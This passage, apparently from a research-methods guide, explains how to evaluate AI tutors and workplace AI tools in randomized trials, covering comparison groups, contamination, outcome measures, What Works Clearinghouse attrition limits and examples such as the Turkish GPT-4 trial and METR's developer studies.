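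Kestin gave both groups the same activities and gave the AI tutor the feedback notes he planned to use in class, according to KQED, so a difference in content can't easily explain the result. But the AI lesson also let students work at home, alone and at their own pace, and it included specially recorded videos. Much of the lesson's quality came from the researchers, who wrote step-by-step solutions for GPT-4 because they did not trust it to produce correct ones. They also built the platform to lead students through each problem in order, because the model did not do this reliably when instructed to.

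Kestin and colleagues attribute most of the gain to personal feedback on demand, and also credit self-pacing. Both explanations are plausible, but only the feedback required a chatbot. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed another group with the same videos, problems and written solutions on the same platform, but no chatbot. The trial measured only the overall difference between a carefully built AI lesson at home and a good class on the same material.

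Novelty is another possible cause of the advantage. People often try harder with something new, and each student used the tutor for only one lesson. A semester-long trial could find a smaller advantage, or a larger one if students learned to use the tutor well.

Novelty and interface matter less when students can't tell which version they are using. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) arranged this for part of a trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. The trial included 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools, who already used the mathematics platform of Eedi, an education company, for an hour a week. Over seven weeks in May and June 2025, the platform gave students help whenever they got the first question of a study unit wrong. For 91 students, the help was a hint written in advance for that mistake. For the other 74, it was a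 text chat with one of 17 experienced tutors.

The platform then randomized each chat separately. In some chats the tutor wrote the messages. In others LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted them, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced each draft before the student saw it. Students had agreed that their tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of chat. Tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed. A later check of the drafts found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

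| Outcome after the help | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the original mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered at least one question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first question of the next unit is the best test of learning, because students saw it before getting any help with it. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on that question was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers estimate a 93.6% probability that the lead is above zero, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out that LearnLM had no advantage.

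Both kinds of chat included a qualified teacher, so comparing them isolates the effect of giving a human tutor AI drafts, but doesn't show what LearnLM would achieve alone. Tutors changed about a quarter of the drafts, most often to adjust the pace when LearnLM kept generating probing questions for a student who had lost patience. Without a tutor, students would have received those drafts unedited. The comparison with written hints doesn't isolate LearnLM's effect either, because the students who chatted also had a live human's attention.

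Three of the five tutors interviewed described learning from LearnLM's drafts. If they used its questions in chats they wrote themselves, those chats improved too, and the trial understates the difference between the two kinds of chat. Students also moved between the two kinds, so a good session with LearnLM could help a student in a later session without it. The LearnLM Team acknowledge that measuring the effect of months with the model would require each student to get one kind of support throughout.

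### The same software without the AI

Switching off an AI feature for the comparison group, and keeping everything else the same, is the cleanest way to isolate its effect. VoxDev's *Using EdTech in the classroom* describes AI as an extension of practice software, which can already match exercises to a student's level and give instant feedback. If that is right, an AI tutor needs to outperform good practice software.

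Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI to the Test*, made this comparison with 8,647 primary school students in 315 classes in rural China. They randomly assigned each class to one of three activities: practice software that used AI to tailor instruction to each student, the same type of software without personalization, or other educational activities without software. The AI software did not significantly improve achievement, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out anything more than a trivial gain. This held for weaker and stronger students and for easier and harder questions. For students in the middle third, the AI version may have been slightly worse than the version without personalization.

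The claim of precision is credible. With about 27 students in a class and the WWC's assumed intraclass correlation of 0.20, the design effect is about 6.3. Each group of 105 classes then provides about as much precision as 460 individually randomized students, so any comparison between two groups has a margin of error of about ±0.13 SD. Adjusting for earlier scores would narrow the margin further.

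However, we can learn little about chatbots from this result. Although Stanford SCALE's *Impact*, a list of randomized trials, gives the publication date as December 2026, students used the software from April to June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released (Loyalka, 2021, registration for *Adaptive versus Non-adaptive EdTech*). The "AI" in the title is a system that adapts practice to the student, and comparing it with non-adaptive software isolates the value of that adaptation. The result is strong evidence that this software's personalization added nothing useful in these schools, but the trial did not test a tutor that can discuss a mistake with a student.

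*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with a language model. More than 6,000 students at 20 middle schools in Tennessee spent one mathematics lesson on NUMI, a practice platform built for the study. All got the same videos, questions and instant feedback. After a mistake, students without AI saw a worked solution, while those with AI could get a guided walkthrough from a tutor designed not to give direct answers. The platform randomized students individually at login, so students in both groups sat in the same room with the same teacher. The platform was also new to both groups.

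The platform also randomly assigned each student one of two topics to practise, and required a random half of the students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. About a week later, the students took a four-question test in class, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on the other.

Under the three-in-a-row rule, students with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher than students without it on the test question matching their first exercise, a marginally significant difference. On the matching question from the topic they had not practised, the AI made essentially no difference, as we would expect if the tutor had helped specifically with the practised material. Without the rule, the AI made almost no difference to the test results. The gain under the rule was small, but so was the amount of tutoring, and the gain was about as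 large as the benefit of practising the topic at all.

Even this comparison changes two things at once, since the AI group got a guided dialogue and the other group got a finished solution. A walkthrough that teachers had written in advance might have done as well as the AI's. Other evidence suggests that the AI may add only modest value. In *One Click Away*, a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, the gains from Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

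### When the comparison group already uses chatbots

Many people in a comparison group "without AI" may use it anyway, a problem methodologists call contamination. Students who carry on as usual can open a public chatbot at home, and researchers can do little to stop them. Suppose a trial offers an AI tutor to half its students. In that half, 90% use the tutor, but 60% of the comparison group use a similar chatbot on their own. The trial then tests the effect of a 30-point difference in use, rather than the effect of AI compared with no AI.

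If using such a tool for a term raises scores by 0.20 SD, the intention-to-treat estimate will be 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.06 SD. A reader who took this for the effect of using AI would underestimate that effect by a factor of more than three. The smaller effect is also harder to detect. In a trial that randomizes individuals, an 80% chance of detecting an effect takes about 393 students in each group if the effect is 0.20 SD and about 4,360 if it is 0.06 SD.

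Dividing 0.06 by 0.30 gives a complier effect of 0.20 SD. If the offer put nobody off using AI, this effect applies only to the 30% of students who used a chatbot because of the offer. Another 60% would have used one in either group, and 10% in neither. Because the compliers needed an offer to start, they may use AI quite differently from classmates who started without one.

The 60% of students who would have used a chatbot anyway had much the same experience in both groups, so their results cancel out. If chatbots were harming their learning, both groups' averages would fall by the same amount and the trial would not detect the harm. A contaminated trial can therefore find that offering a tool does no harm, even in a school where similar tools are harming most students.

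Contamination can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose the tutor coaches its users and raises their scores by 0.10 SD, while the public chatbot gives away answers and lowers its users' scores by 0.10 SD. In the group offered the tutor, 90% use it and nobody uses the public chatbot, so the average rises by 0.09 SD. In the comparison group, 60% use the public chatbot, so the average falls by 0.06 SD. The difference is 0.15 SD, which is larger than the 0.10 SD the tutor adds for people who would otherwise have used no AI. Dividing by the 30-point difference in AI use would give 0.50 SD, five times the tutor's true effect, because that calculation is valid only if everyone who used AI used the same kind.

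The 0.15 SD figure is the effect of providing the tutor at a university whose students already use public chatbots, as long as they switch to it, and it does not apply to a school whose students use no AI. Researchers therefore need to record which tools people in both groups use, and how much. The tutor's logs don't show what the comparison group uses, and surveys may understate the use of public chatbots where teachers forbid them.

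The date of a trial matters for the same reason. In 2021, the comparison classes in rural China could not use ChatGPT. If researchers repeated an early chatbot trial today with the same tool, they could find a smaller effect because more of the comparison group would be using AI.

### Effects without an identifiable cause

Vague comparisons cause more trouble when researchers average results across studies. A 2025 meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues found a large average effect of 0.70 SD across 62 experimental studies of ChatGPT in education. *ChatGPT in education: An effect in search of a cause* (Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues, 2025) uses that meta-analysis as its example of a field where researchers report effects without being able to say what caused them.

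They argue that to interpret an effect, readers must know exactly what the treated students did with ChatGPT, what the comparison students did instead, and whether the outcome validly measured learning. They checked a subset of the studies in the meta-analysis, and only a small minority met all three conditions. They think that the gains may be real, but that nobody can yet confidently attribute them to ChatGPT, and that the average could be too low as well as too high.

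*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, including Weidlich, 2026) then checked, for every study in the meta-analysis, whether the two groups had the same teaching methods apart from what only ChatGPT could offer, the same practice for the test, and the same time to learn. A study failed the check on methods if, for instance, one group could ask ChatGPT for help with problems while the other had no help, but it passed if the other group could ask a teacher.

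Of the 63 comparisons examined, only six clearly matched the groups in all three respects. Teaching methods differed in 19, and in 18 of those the difference favoured the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT students did significantly better on a direct measure of learning in 27 comparisons, but the groups were clearly comparable in only one of these. A second meta-analysis, by Wang and Fan, reported an even larger average effect of 0.87 SD from many of the same studies. It was retracted in April 2026 because discrepancies undermined confidence in its results.

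Much of the problem is missing information rather than proven bias. In 33 of the 63 comparisons, the researchers described the groups too thinly to judge whether the teaching methods matched. Counting every unclear case as a pass brings the number of passing comparisons to 43. The review also had too few well-matched comparisons to estimate how large ChatGPT's effect would have been in better studies.

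As Lawson and colleagues recount, Richard Clark made this argument in 1983. He claimed that media do not themselves influence learning, and that differences between them usually come from the teaching methods or content used with them. Robert Kozma replied in 1991 that a medium can make certain methods possible, and that the two together can affect learning. Kozma's reply is the best answer to Weidlich and colleagues. A school can't afford a human tutor who responds to every mistake by every student, but it may be able to afford a chatbot that does. If the comparison group also gets a personal response to every mistake, the trial leaves out the main benefit a school would want from the chatbot.

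This is a good defence of trials like the one at Harvard, which compared a well-described AI lesson with a well-described class. A physics department choosing between the two can use the result without knowing which part of the lesson caused it. The defence doesn't support the conclusion that ChatGPT itself improves learning, because a cheaper tool with the same exercises and feedback might do as well. It also doesn't justify a study whose comparison group got “traditional instruction” with no further description. A school can't tell whether that was better or worse than what its own students already get, so it can't tell whether ChatGPT would be an improvement.

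## What is measured, and whether the AI is present during the test

Suppose students who practise algebra with a chatbot get 80% of the exercises right, while classmates who practise without one get 60%. The next day both groups take a test without AI, where the first group scores 55% and the second 60%. The chatbot raised students' performance by 20 points while they had it but lowered their unaided performance by five, a loss that researchers would miss if they looked only at the exercises.

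Whether to measure performance with or without the tool depends on whether people will keep using it. An insurance company that plans to keep its drafting assistant needs to know how many good letters its clerks write with it. A school needs to know what students can do alone, because algebra exercises are useful only as practice. Many cases fall in between. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) gives the example of a student who leaves the arithmetic to a tool and concentrates on explaining why an equation applies. Using the tool this way is reasonable if the lesson is about the equation. If the tool can solve the whole exercise, the teacher may need a separate task to find out what the student learned.

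In the 20 causal studies that Fesler and colleagues reviewed, students generally did better at mathematics practice, programming and writing when they had AI, but results were mixed when they worked without it. Lawson and colleagues found studies in which the ChatGPT group could still use ChatGPT on the final test. They compare this to an open-book exam, where higher scores are weak evidence of learning.

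### What the WWC requires of a measure

The What Works Clearinghouse has four requirements for an outcome measure. The first is face validity, which means the measure must appear to measure what the researchers claim. A "reading comprehension" test that only checks how fluently students read would fail. By the same logic, an essay written with a chatbot would fail as a measure of the student's own writing ability, though it could be a good measure of the essays students hand in.

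The second requirement is reliability, which means that repeated measurements would give similar scores. The WWC's minimum is 0.60 for internal consistency (how well the questions on a test agree with one another), 0.40 for the correlation between two sittings and 0.50 for the correlation between two markers. Random errors don't bias the comparison between groups, but they spread out the scores and make effects harder to detect. If a test's reliability is r, an effect measured in SDs is multiplied by √r. At the minimum of 0.60, a true effect of 0.20 SD appears as about 0.15 SD, and a trial that randomizes individuals needs about 655 students in each group to detect it, compared with 393 with a perfectly reliable test.

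The third requirement is that the measure must not be overaligned, meaning that it must not give one group an unfair advantage. Suppose an AI tutor drills students on ten words, and the final test covers those ten and ten others. Students with the tutor know nine of the drilled words and five of the rest, or 70% of the test. The comparison group knows five of each, or 50%. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the drilled words, so it overstates the tutor's effect on students' vocabulary. A test can also be overaligned if only one group is familiar with its format. The rule does not apply to material that somebody has to teach, such as the alphabet, so reviewers must judge whether the content is worth learning in its own right. The after-school trial in Nigeria is a borderline case, because its test included questions on AI and only the participants had sessions with a chatbot.

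Finally, researchers must collect the data in the same way from both groups. They can't test one group on a laptop in June and the other on paper in May, or let only one group use AI on a test of learning. The insurance company, though, is testing the effect of having AI, so only one group should have it. In that trial, the requirement applies to scoring, and the same reviewers should score both groups' letters, ideally without knowing which clerks had the assistant.

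The WWC counts a measure as nonindependent if the tool's developer created it, or if the study's authors created it and it is not in wider use. Such a measure can still meet all four requirements, but in some subject areas the WWC will not treat a result based on it as a main finding. The concern is that people who build a tool may write a test that suits it, even without meaning to. Effects do tend to be larger on researchers' own tests.

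### The trial in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial to measure students both with AI and after it was taken away. In the autumn of 2023, the researchers gave nearly a thousand students at a large Turkish high school different kinds of access to GPT-4 for mathematics practice. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025.

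An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail. About 50 classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics curriculum. In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic. Students then worked through practice problems under one of three conditions, which stayed the same for their class all semester:

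- In the comparison classes, students had their notes and textbook, but no laptop.
- In the "GPT Base" classes, they also had a chat interface much like ChatGPT. Its instructions contained the problem and told GPT-4 to help the student solve it.
- In the "GPT Tutor" classes, they had the same interface, but its instructions also contained the correct solution, common mistakes and teachers' advice on how to respond to them. They told GPT-4 to give hints and never the full solution.

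At the end of every session, all students took an exam without laptops, books or notes. Each exam problem was conceptually very similar to one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

A computer program assigned classes to the three conditions, balancing their measured characteristics and allowing for a limited supply of laptops. The school had already placed students in classes at random, except in honours classes, which the researchers left out of the main analysis. They calculated standard errors by class.

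| Condition | Practice score, with any AI | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The two GPT rows add the estimated effects to the comparison group's averages. GPT Base raised practice scores by 13.7 points, or 48% of the comparison group's average, and GPT Tutor raised them by 36.1 points, or 127%. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 5.4 points lower than the comparison group, which is the widely quoted 17% reduction and equals about 0.19 SD. The 95% margin of error is about ±4.3 points, so the trial is good evidence of harm, but the size of the harm is uncertain. The result does not meet the stricter 0.005 significance threshold that the AI guidelines propose for novel claims.

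Students who practiced with GPT Tutor scored 0.4 points lower on the exam than the comparison group, with a margin of error of about ±2.5 points. The added instructions therefore seem to have prevented most of the harm. But GPT Tutor produced no detectable gain on the exam, even though it more than doubled practice scores, and the trial makes a gain of more than about two points unlikely.

Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a crutch. The most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers asked it that repeatedly, it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes lowered students' practice scores, and arithmetic errors, which students should have been able to catch, lowered them about as much as errors of logic. The researchers found no evidence that the errors of logic also lowered scores on the matching exam problems, though we would expect lower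 scores if students had studied the faulty solutions and believed them. Both patterns suggest that students copied answers, which they had a reason to do because practice counted towards their grades.

Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so the trial's results on problems where GPT Base made no errors are a rough guide to the effects they might have. On those problems, the estimated gain in practice was 36 points, about the same as with GPT Tutor. The estimated loss on the exam was 3.5 points, with a margin of about ±5. A more accurate chatbot would therefore have raised practice scores much more, but it could still have harmed learning.

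One author, a mathematics teacher and former head of department at the school, led the writing of the problems and exams, so the exam is nonindependent by the WWC's definition. It does not seem overaligned, because students in all three conditions worked on the same practice problems and the topics came from the national syllabus. Graduate students hired by the researchers marked the work without knowing who had used AI, so that teachers' expectations could not affect the scores.

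Students who learn with a chatbot sometimes outperform those who learn without one, even on a test taken without AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI wrote better essays, by 0.34 SD, which could reflect either learning or the chatbot's own writing. But they scored 0.28 SD higher on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. These students most often asked the chatbot to explain concepts, whereas the Turkish students with GPT Base mostly asked for answers. That may account for the opposite results, though the two trials also differed in the students' age, the subject and the task.

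### A lesson check and an outside test

Tutor CoPilot is an AI tool for human tutors. When a student makes a mistake in an online mathematics session, the tutor can click a button to get several suggested replies from GPT-4, then edit one or ignore them all. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of the tool from March to May 2024 with 783 tutors from the company FEV Tutor and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 in a southern US school district. The researchers randomly chose which tutors got the tool.

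Sessions ended with an "exit ticket", a short check on the lesson. Students had to pass it to move on, and tutors could not help them with it. Students passed in 66% of sessions with tutors who had Tutor CoPilot and in 62% of sessions with other tutors, a statistically significant difference. These figures count students who never attempted the ticket as not passing. The attempt rate was about two points higher in the Tutor CoPilot group, a difference that could be due to chance. If the pass rate among students who attempted the ticket had been the same in both groups, the extra attempts alone would have accounted for about 1.4 of the four points.

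The researchers originally registered students' end-of-year scores on MAP, a standardized mathematics test, as their outcome. But the platform matched students to whichever tutor was available, so most students had few sessions with Tutor CoPilot, and the researchers switched to outcomes they could measure in each session, including the exit ticket. On MAP, they estimate that a student whose tutors always had the tool would score 0.004 SD lower than a student whose tutors never did, with a standard error of 0.05 and thus a margin of error of about ±0.10 SD.

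The MAP result does not show that the tool failed. Wang and colleagues calculate that a full year with it would raise MAP scores by only 0.024 SD, well within that margin. They assume that a student attends 30 sessions a year and passes four more exit tickets per 100 sessions with the tool, or 1.2 more a year. In the previous year's data, each additional ticket passed was associated with a MAP score 0.02 SD higher. The calculation assumes that passing a ticket causes the higher score, but students who pass more tickets may also attend more sessions or work harder. The researchers estimate that a trial would need about 16,000 students to confirm an effect that small.

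The trial therefore provides decent evidence that Tutor CoPilot helped students pass the end-of-lesson check, but almost none on whether they knew more mathematics at the end of the year. An outside test would have been especially valuable because the checks came from the tutoring platform, and one of the authors had worked part-time for the company to build Tutor CoPilot into it. The latest version of the paper dates from November 2025, according to *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials. FEV Tutor had shut down by January 2025, though other companies have adapted the idea.

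### Grades, opinions, AI markers and activity logs

Course grades are easy to collect, and the WWC accepts grade averages as reliable if every school in the study calculates them the same way. But grades usually include homework, which students can do with AI. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* warns that unsupervised coursework is therefore a risky way to assess students. Suppose homework counts for 40% of a grade and exams for 60%. If a chatbot raises homework marks by ten points and lowers exam marks by four, the average grade rises by 1.6 points even though students have learned less. Also, if instructors grade on a curve that gives every class the same average, a trial that randomizes classes can't find any effect on grades, whatever students learn.

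In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 students in a course on mathematical proof at Carnegie Mellon University to get access to AI help after either the first midterm or the second. Students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on the homework between the midterms, but their scores on the second midterm, taken without AI, did not differ significantly from the other students'. In the 19-university trial, instructors supervised exams and banned AI from them, so the exam scores did not include help from AI.

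Students are poor judges of how much a tool has taught them. In the Turkish trial, students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam, but both groups were wrong. Ratings can also be too high to show much improvement. Students whose tutors did not have Tutor CoPilot rated their sessions 4.8 out of 5 on average, so even much better sessions could hardly have raised the score.

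An AI that marks exams or essays may favour one group even if it gives the same essay the same mark every time, so a reliability check can miss the bias. Suppose it adds five points to any essay in a polished, chatbot-like style, and 60% of the essays in the AI group have that style compared with 20% in the other. The AI group then gains an average advantage of two points from style alone. Researchers can check for this by having people mark a random sample of essays from both groups without knowing which group each came from. If the AI's marks exceed theirs by more in one group than in the other, the comparison is biased.

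Researchers also use AI to classify what people write, and this needs the same kind of check. When people do the classifying, the WWC requires two of them to agree on at least 80% of a sample. For Chen and colleagues, two students labelled 80 chatbot sessions by whether the user wanted help, an answer or something else, and they agreed on 73 (91%). This shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but a model labelled the sessions used in the analysis, so researchers must also compare its labels with people's to check that it applied the categories in the same way.

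Message counts have the same weakness as login counts. In the Turkish trial, the GPT Tutor group sent more messages per problem than the GPT Base group and did better on the exam. At Carnegie Mellon, students who sent more messages to the chatbot did worse on the next exam, perhaps because struggling students asked for more help or because students used the chatbot instead of thinking for themselves. Speed is also ambiguous, because a company could read a drop in time spent as efficiency even if students learned less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a non-experimental study of millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained from them.

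### The case for testing people with the AI

The main argument for measuring assisted performance is that many people will have AI whenever they do the task. Few employers would judge an accountant by their work without a spreadsheet. Using AI well is also a skill that people can learn, and an exam that bans AI can't measure it. *Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* describes research by Xiao and colleagues, who found that graduate engineering students scored 36% higher on average in exams with AI. Those who learned to write good prompts and evaluate the answers critically improved over time.

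Part of a low score without AI may also reflect reduced effort rather than lack of knowledge. In the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had just used AI did worse on later tasks without it and gave up sooner. Participants in a task on fractions were told that their pay did not depend on how many problems they answered correctly, so they had little reason to persist. Reduced effort is a weaker explanation for the results of the Turkish trial, where the exam counted towards students' grades.

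The case against testing people with AI present is that their scores can hide how little they contribute. If a clerk approves every AI draft unread, the letters may be excellent until the AI makes a mistake that only a competent clerk would catch. People may also lose the skill needed to check AI as they use it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. This is only a before-and-after comparison, so the fall may have other causes. In randomized research, programmers mastered an unfamiliar software library less well when they learned it with AI.

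But using AI at work does not always erode skill. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant later did better without it, while junior lawyers did not. An employer that plans to keep a tool should therefore judge it mainly by how well employees work with it, but also test some of them without it, especially trainees and anyone responsible for catching the AI's mistakes. A school should give more weight to the test without AI, because students still need to learn the skills they would use to judge a chatbot's answers.

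A school that also wants to prepare students for work with AI can measure how well they work with and without it in one trial. Suppose 200 students learn with a chatbot and 200 without, and researchers then randomly choose half of each group to take the final test with AI. The difference between the groups among students tested without AI shows how learning with the chatbot affected what they can do alone, and the difference among those tested with AI shows how it affected their ability to work with AI. Each comparison involves 200 students instead of 400, so its margin of error grows from about ±0.20 SD to ±0.28 SD.

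## Participants who drop out or refuse

Random assignment gives a trial two similar groups at the start. But researchers can compare only the people whose results they have at the end, and by then some participants will have moved away, lost interest or stopped answering emails. If the tool influences who stays, the remaining groups may no longer be similar.

Suppose a trial randomly assigns 100 students to an AI tutor that has no effect on test scores and 100 to a comparison group. Each group contains 50 strong students, who would score 80 on the final test, and 50 weaker ones, who would score 60, so each group would average 70 if everyone took the test. In the tutor group, 20 of the weaker students get discouraged and skip the test, and the remaining 80 students average 72.5. Everyone in the comparison group takes the test, and their average is 70, so the tutor appears to raise scores by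 2.5 points.

Equal losses don't guarantee a fair comparison either. If 20 strong students in the comparison group also skip the test, perhaps because they resent missing out on the AI, the remaining students in that group average 67.5. Both groups have lost 20%, but the false effect has doubled to five points. The false effect disappears only if the same kind of student leaves both groups in equal numbers. If 20 weaker students were missing from each group, both would average 72.5.

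### How the WWC sets its limits

The What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) measures overall attrition, the share of everyone assigned whose outcome is missing, and differential attrition, the difference between the two groups' loss rates. In a trial with 100 students per group, losing 20 students from the tutor group alone gives an overall attrition of 10% and a differential attrition of 20 percentage points. Neither figure shows whether the missing students were strong or weak, and researchers rarely know, so the WWC uses a statistical model to estimate how much bias the losses could cause. It calls attrition high if the potential bias reaches 0.05 standard deviations.

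*Assessing Attrition Bias*, the technical paper behind the standard, sets out the model. Everyone has a hidden tendency to stay in the trial, z, which follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and an SD of 1. If a share P of a group stays, it consists of the people with the highest z. The outcome, y, also measured in SDs, depends partly on z:

y = α × z + everything else

Here α is the correlation between the tendency to stay and the outcome. If α is 0, the people who leave are no different on average from those who stay, and their absence only makes the result less precise. The larger α is, the more the people who stay outperform the group as a whole. The tool has no effect in this model, so any expected difference between those who stay in the two groups is bias:

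bias = α₁ × φ(z₁) / P₁ − α₂ × φ(z₂) / P₂

The subscripts stand for the two groups, z₁ and z₂ are the cut-offs above which people stay, and φ is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. The term φ(z) / P is the average z of those who stay.

Suppose 75% of the tutor group and 85% of the comparison group take the final test. The average z of the test-takers is 0.42 in the tutor group and 0.27 in the comparison group. Under the WWC's optimistic assumptions, α is 0.27 for the tutor group, which lost more people, and 0.22 for the comparison group. The potential bias is 0.27 × 0.42 − 0.22 × 0.27, or about 0.05 SD. Under the WWC's cautious assumptions, the α values are 0.45 and 0.39, and the potential bias is about 0.08 SD.

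The paper estimates realistic values of α from three large trials that the research company Mathematica ran for the Institute of Education Sciences. The final scores of students who left were unknown, so the paper compares their pretest scores with those of the students who stayed. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.28 and differed by at most 0.06 between the two groups of a trial. Even the optimistic assumptions are near the top of that range. The cautious ones are meant for trials in which leaving may be more strongly related to the outcome.

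This table gives the largest gap between the groups' loss rates that still counts as low attrition:

| Overall loss | Cautious limit | Optimistic limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 points | 10.9 points |
| 20% | 5.4 points | 10.0 points |
| 30% | 4.1 points | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 1.0 point | 3.7 points |

Once overall loss reaches 58%, attrition counts as high under the cautious limit even if both groups lost the same share. The rule at the 19 universities removed students without consent only from AI classes, which opened an attrition gap of roughly 20 percentage points between the groups in the student-level data, almost twice the largest gap the WWC allows.

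In a cluster trial, reviewers apply the limits twice, first to the classes or schools and then to the students in those that remain. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 15 of 30 schools to use an AI tutor, and five of those 15 withdraw. Overall loss is 17% and the difference in loss between the two groups is 33 percentage points, so the trial fails the first check even if every student in the other 25 schools takes the test.

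Reviewers choose between the two limits by asking whether the tool could affect who stays. If students use a mathematics program during ordinary lessons, most who leave will do so for unrelated reasons, such as a family move, so the optimistic limit is reasonable. But a chatbot that students choose to use at home may itself affect who stays, since one student may find it dull and abandon the course while another keeps going because of it. The WWC tells reviewers to use the cautious limit for programmes outside school hours, for elective courses, for university programmes that could affect enrolment, and for any case where they cannot decide.

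Researchers often fill in missing scores with predictions, a technique called imputation. The WWC still counts people with predicted scores as lost, so a trial with 90 real scores and 10 predicted ones has 10% attrition. The predictions are based on students who stayed and had similar records. If a student left because she had fallen behind since the pretest, a prediction based on that pretest will be too high, and researchers can't detect the error from the data.

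### GPT-4 in an online coding class

A tool can change who takes the test even if few people use it. *The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 trial in Code in Place, a free online coding course with students from 146 countries. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of the 5,831 students still active after the first week to get access to GPT-4 on the course website. They emailed these students about it, and an introduction on the site described the benefits and risks, including false answers and possible harm to learning. Nine days after access began, all students could take an optional four-hour exam.

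Of the students offered GPT-4, 44.1% took the exam, compared with 48.4% of the others. The difference of 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 6.9) remains significant after a correction for the 15 tests the researchers ran. The course recorded whether each student took the exam, so no data are missing for this outcome, and the trial is good evidence that the offer reduced participation. The offer also reduced homework completion in week 6 by 4.6 points. Nie and colleagues were surprised, because other optional features they had advertised in the same way had increased engagement in the course.

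Only 14.2% of the students offered GPT-4 used it before the exam. If they alone accounted for the 4.3-point fall in exam participation, their own participation must have dropped by 4.3 ÷ 0.142, or about 30 points. But 62.4% of these users took the exam, so about 93% would have had to take it if they hadn't been offered GPT-4, nearly double the rate in the comparison group. It seems more likely that the email or the introduction put off some students who never opened the tool. Nie and colleagues suggest that reading about GPT-4 may have made students doubt that they could get a programming job. The fall was larger among students aged 23 to 40 and those with some coding experience, which fits that explanation but doesn't establish it.

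Exam scores are much harder to interpret. Among students who took the exam, those offered GPT-4 averaged 87.0 points and the others averaged 86.1, a difference of about 0.05 SD. But 54.2% of students have no score. At that level, the WWC allows the share of students without scores to differ between the groups by 0.4 percentage points under its cautious limit or 2.8 under its optimistic one. The actual difference was 4.3 percentage points, which exceeds both. For this trial, the WWC's formula gives a potential bias of 0.06 SD under the optimistic assumptions and 0.08 SD under the cautious ones. Both are larger than the estimated effect, so the exam scores can't show whether the offer improved learning.

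The result also depends on how researchers treat the missing scores. If every missing score counts as zero, the students offered GPT-4 average 38.4 and the others 41.7, so the offer seems harmful. Nie and colleagues rightly reject that method, because students who had no time for the exam would not all have scored zero. They also used a machine-learning model to predict the missing scores, and estimated that the group offered GPT-4 scored 0.67 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.37 to 1.72).

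Students who used GPT-4 because of the offer gained an estimated 6.9 points on the exam (90% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.1), but the result is not significant after correction for multiple tests. This complier effect is also weak evidence because more than half of the scores behind it are predictions, and because it is valid only if the offer affected scores solely through use of GPT-4. That assumption is doubtful if, as the participation figures suggest, the offer also changed how much homework other students did.

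### Developers who would not work without AI

People can also refuse to enter a trial. A trial of those who volunteer is still fair, but its results may reveal little about those who refused. This has become a problem for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in its trials with experienced open-source software developers.

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to speed them up, Fortune reported. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

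METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Across more than 800 tasks, AI seemed to reduce the time tasks took by 18% for returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new ones (15% less to 9% more). Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call these data an unreliable guide to the real effect, mainly because more developers than before declined to take part if it meant working without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks higher expectations of AI put developers off more than the lower pay did, but because both changed between the trials, their effects can't be separated.

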